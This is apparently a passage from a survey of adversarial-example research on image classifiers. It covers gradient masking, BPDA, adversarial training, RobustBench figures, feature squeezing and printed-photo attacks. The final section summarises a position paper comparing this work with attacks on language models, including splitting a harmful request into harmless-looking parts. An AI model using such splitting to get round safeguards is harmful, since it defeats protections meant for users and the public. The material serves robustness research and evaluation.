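Distillation is the standard example of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues had tested it with a strong attack of the time, but not with one that took the defence into account. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask anyone proposing a defence to find out why an attack fails and whether a small modification would make it work again. For distillation, that modification was dividing by a constant that the defender had chosen and published.

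Other defences had the same problem as distillation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018 and found masked gradients in seven. They broke six of those completely and one partly. For steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding, their attack runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

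It may also be a sign of masking if adversarial images made on an ordinary network or a substitute fool the model. Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks this way, using images that an undefended network misclassified by a wide margin. They suggest that every new defence should be shown to resist such images.

AutoAttack catches many cases of masking, but not all. RobustBench lists the accuracy that AutoAttack leaves next to the lowest that any known attack has left. For some CIFAR-10 models the two differ:

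- The defence by Xiao and colleagues, which kept 18.50% of images safe from AutoAttack, keeps only 7.40% when the attacker restarts the random search of Square Attack 30 times and adds one run of Auto-PGD. A separate test of the same kind of defence on another network left 0.16%.
- A network with an added block based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Images made on the network it was built from brought this down to 64.20%. The original network, if it is the one listed separately, scores 66.56%, so the added block apparently made things slightly worse.
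- MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network, which seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced the figure to 73.10%, and the gain disappeared.

The MeanSparse case is easy to miss, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls that model the most robust in the CIFAR-10 ranking, at 75.28%. *Adversarial Frontiers* notes that high robust accuracy under AutoAttack can mean either a strong defence or a weak attack.

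### Training on adversarial images

The defence that has held up best is to train the network on adversarial images. Papernot and colleagues tried a simple form of this in the paper that introduced JSMA. They added 18,000 adversarial digits to the MNIST training set, retrained the network, and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average successful attack changed 37.5% more pixels, a real but modest improvement. This approach is limited because the added images were adversarial for the old network, and a fixed set of images doesn't address the retrained network's own weak points.

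Mądry and colleagues made new adversarial images throughout training instead. They wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over the weights: the average over all training images of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack on the current network. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed images. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of images, then uses the perturbed images to update the weights.

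A linear classifier, whose score an attacker can lower by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, shows how this changes what a network learns. Take an image of a 3, a budget of 0.1, and two possible classifiers, where a positive score means "3":

| Classifier | Sum of absolute weights | Ordinary score | Ordinary loss | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.2 | 2.0 | 0.13 | −1.92 | 2.06 |
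| B | 5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training selects A because it is more confident than B about the unaltered image. Adversarial training selects B because it still gives the right label under the worst perturbation. In practice, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

It also costs computation. If PGD takes ten steps, each update of the weights needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

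How well adversarial training works depends on the attack it uses. If PGD misses the worst perturbations, the network never learns to resist them. A weak attack can even teach the network to mask its gradients, because masking lowers the training loss as well as real resistance does.

### How much resistance training has achieved

The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 8/255 in L-infinity norm. The table shows the most robust model published each year, according to the RobustBench ranking as of April 2026.

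| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 94.78% | None |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Real images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Real images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Real images |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | Real images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

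The 2018 entry is the model by Mądry and colleagues. The ranking has no entries from after 2024, which could mean that progress has stopped or just that fewer people submit models.

Attacks still make the best model mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. Training it took 6,000 times as many synthetic images as there are real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), the paper behind the model, measured how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network and on the amount and quality of the training images. It extended the trend and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. It also found that earlier leading models had used more computation than their robustness required.

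Part of the remaining gap may come from the images rather than the network. The study also showed people some of the images that had fooled its best model, and estimated that people too would reach only about 90% accuracy, because the attack had changed what some of the pictures showed. The human evaluation was small, so the match with the model's 90% may be partly a coincidence.

Models are less accurate on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, with the same budget, the best model in RobustBench correctly labels 42.66% of images under attack and 75.22% without one. On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, 4/255, and the 30 models that Bunzel collected average 46.69% accuracy under attack and 73.12% without one.

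Papers on robust models rarely include the accuracy of the same network with ordinary training. Bunzel looked this up for nearly all of 186 models. On unaltered images, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity perturbations, 3.5 for L2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The comparison is rough because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for about half the models. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The loss also seems smaller for the most robust models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

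Resistance to one kind of change is not resistance to all kinds, and rankings of defences shift with the budget and the size measure.

Certified defences add a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label. The one verified model in the CIFAR-10 ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

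### Rounding, compression and squeezing

Even without a deliberate defence, rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels can undo a very small perturbation, but it barely weakens an attack designed to account for it. Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

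JPEG compression can remove enough of a faint adversarial perturbation to restore the correct label. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily, and adversarial perturbations often consist largely of these. Compression works less well against stronger perturbations and gives little protection once the attacker knows about it. The rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which masks the gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does.

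In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi turned this sort of simplification into a detector, which they called feature squeezing. The system classifies each picture before and after squeezing it, and rejects the picture if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. They used two main kinds of squeezing, which suit different attacks.

One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. With only two levels, a black pixel that FGSM has raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. Grey pixels at the edge of a pen stroke are less protected, since a change from 0.45 to 0.55 turns the squeezed pixel from black to white. JSMA easily defeats this squeezer because it changes pixels by as much as possible.

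The other kind replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If eight pixels in a 3 by 3 square are black and JSMA has turned the ninth white, the median is black and the dot disappears. A faint change over the whole picture passes through this filter more easily, so using both kinds together makes sense.

Feature squeezing did well against attacks that didn't take it into account. Later in 2017, Warren He and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked the whole system instead of the classifier alone. They searched for images that get the same wrong label before and after squeezing, and found ones that needed only small perturbations. Combining several weak defences had not produced a strong one. As with distillation, the early results mostly measured performance against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

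### Printed photographs

Attacks are harder to carry out through a camera, because the attacker no longer controls the exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and gave the resulting images to Inception v3. When FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, the network still mislabelled about two thirds of the photographed images. Printing and photographing caused some of these errors, since the network also mislabelled some photographs of unaltered prints.

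Iterative attacks work better than FGSM on digital files, but their images were more likely to stop fooling the classifier once printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these attacks rely on finer arrangements of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Basic iterative attacks transfer poorly to other networks for a similar reason.

The setup favored the attacker because the prints were flat and the camera faced them almost straight on. An attack on a road sign has to work on a moving camera from many distances and angles and in different lighting. Attackers can prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, but the perturbation then usually has to be larger. Some physical attacks use plainly visible stickers, which are not the small perturbations that this literature mostly measures.

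### Whether real attackers use gradients

Nearly all the evidence on these attacks comes from researchers attacking their own models or testing commercial ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that people who attack machine-learning systems for profit use much simpler methods, and that companies therefore give defences against adversarial images a low priority. In one of their case studies, the phishing pages that had caused trouble for an image-based detector used tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos, which require no knowledge of the detector's gradients.

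Companies also seem to have considered the danger remote. *Ares* (2022), which presents a program for simulating attackers and defenders, cites an earlier survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study or counter them. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* partly attributes this to unconvincing assumptions about attackers in the research.

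This evidence is from 2022 or earlier, and it can't rule out attacks that nobody noticed, because a successful small perturbation leaves a picture that looks normal and an error that looks like any other. Commercial models that accept pictures have become far more common since then, and in 2026 researchers could still fool several of them with transferred images. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals use them. Phishers have little reason to train a substitute model if they can get through by blurring a logo.

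These methods are worth studying even if real attackers don't use them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists protection from attackers as only one motive. Another is that small perturbations expose a difference between people and machines. A classifier can beat people on ordinary images but do no better than random guessing under attack, far worse than even an uninformed person. On this view, robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy on ordinary images doesn't capture.

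### How much progress a decade has brought

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved after a decade of research, and say that many tests of defences still lack rigour. The group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who developed or analysed several of the attacks described here.

Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned with language models, and they use image classifiers as an easier case for comparison. With images, everyone agrees on what counts as an error, the perturbation budget limits what the attacker may do, and an automatic search can use the gradient to find strong attacks. With language models, there is no comparable definition of a harmful answer, attackers may type anything, and the input consists of separate words instead of continuous pixel values. People still find better attacks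 on these models than programs do. Since researchers could not solve the image problem in ten years, Rando and colleagues see little reason to expect quick success with language models.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies. One is that small perturbations were always a simplified stand-in for real security, so a field that moves on to real systems may be making progress even if its problems look messier. Another is that a language model may have an easier task in one respect, because it only has to avoid certain outputs in any context, whereas an image classifier must still label cats "cat" and guacamole "guacamole". Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

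A third reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against worst-case ones.

For image classifiers, the CIFAR-10 figures support a milder version of their complaint. Robust accuracy rose from 44% to almost 74% in six years, under a much stricter test than the one used for defensive distillation. This is real progress, but it required very large amounts of synthetic data, and the results cover only small images, ten classes and changes of at most eight brightness levels.
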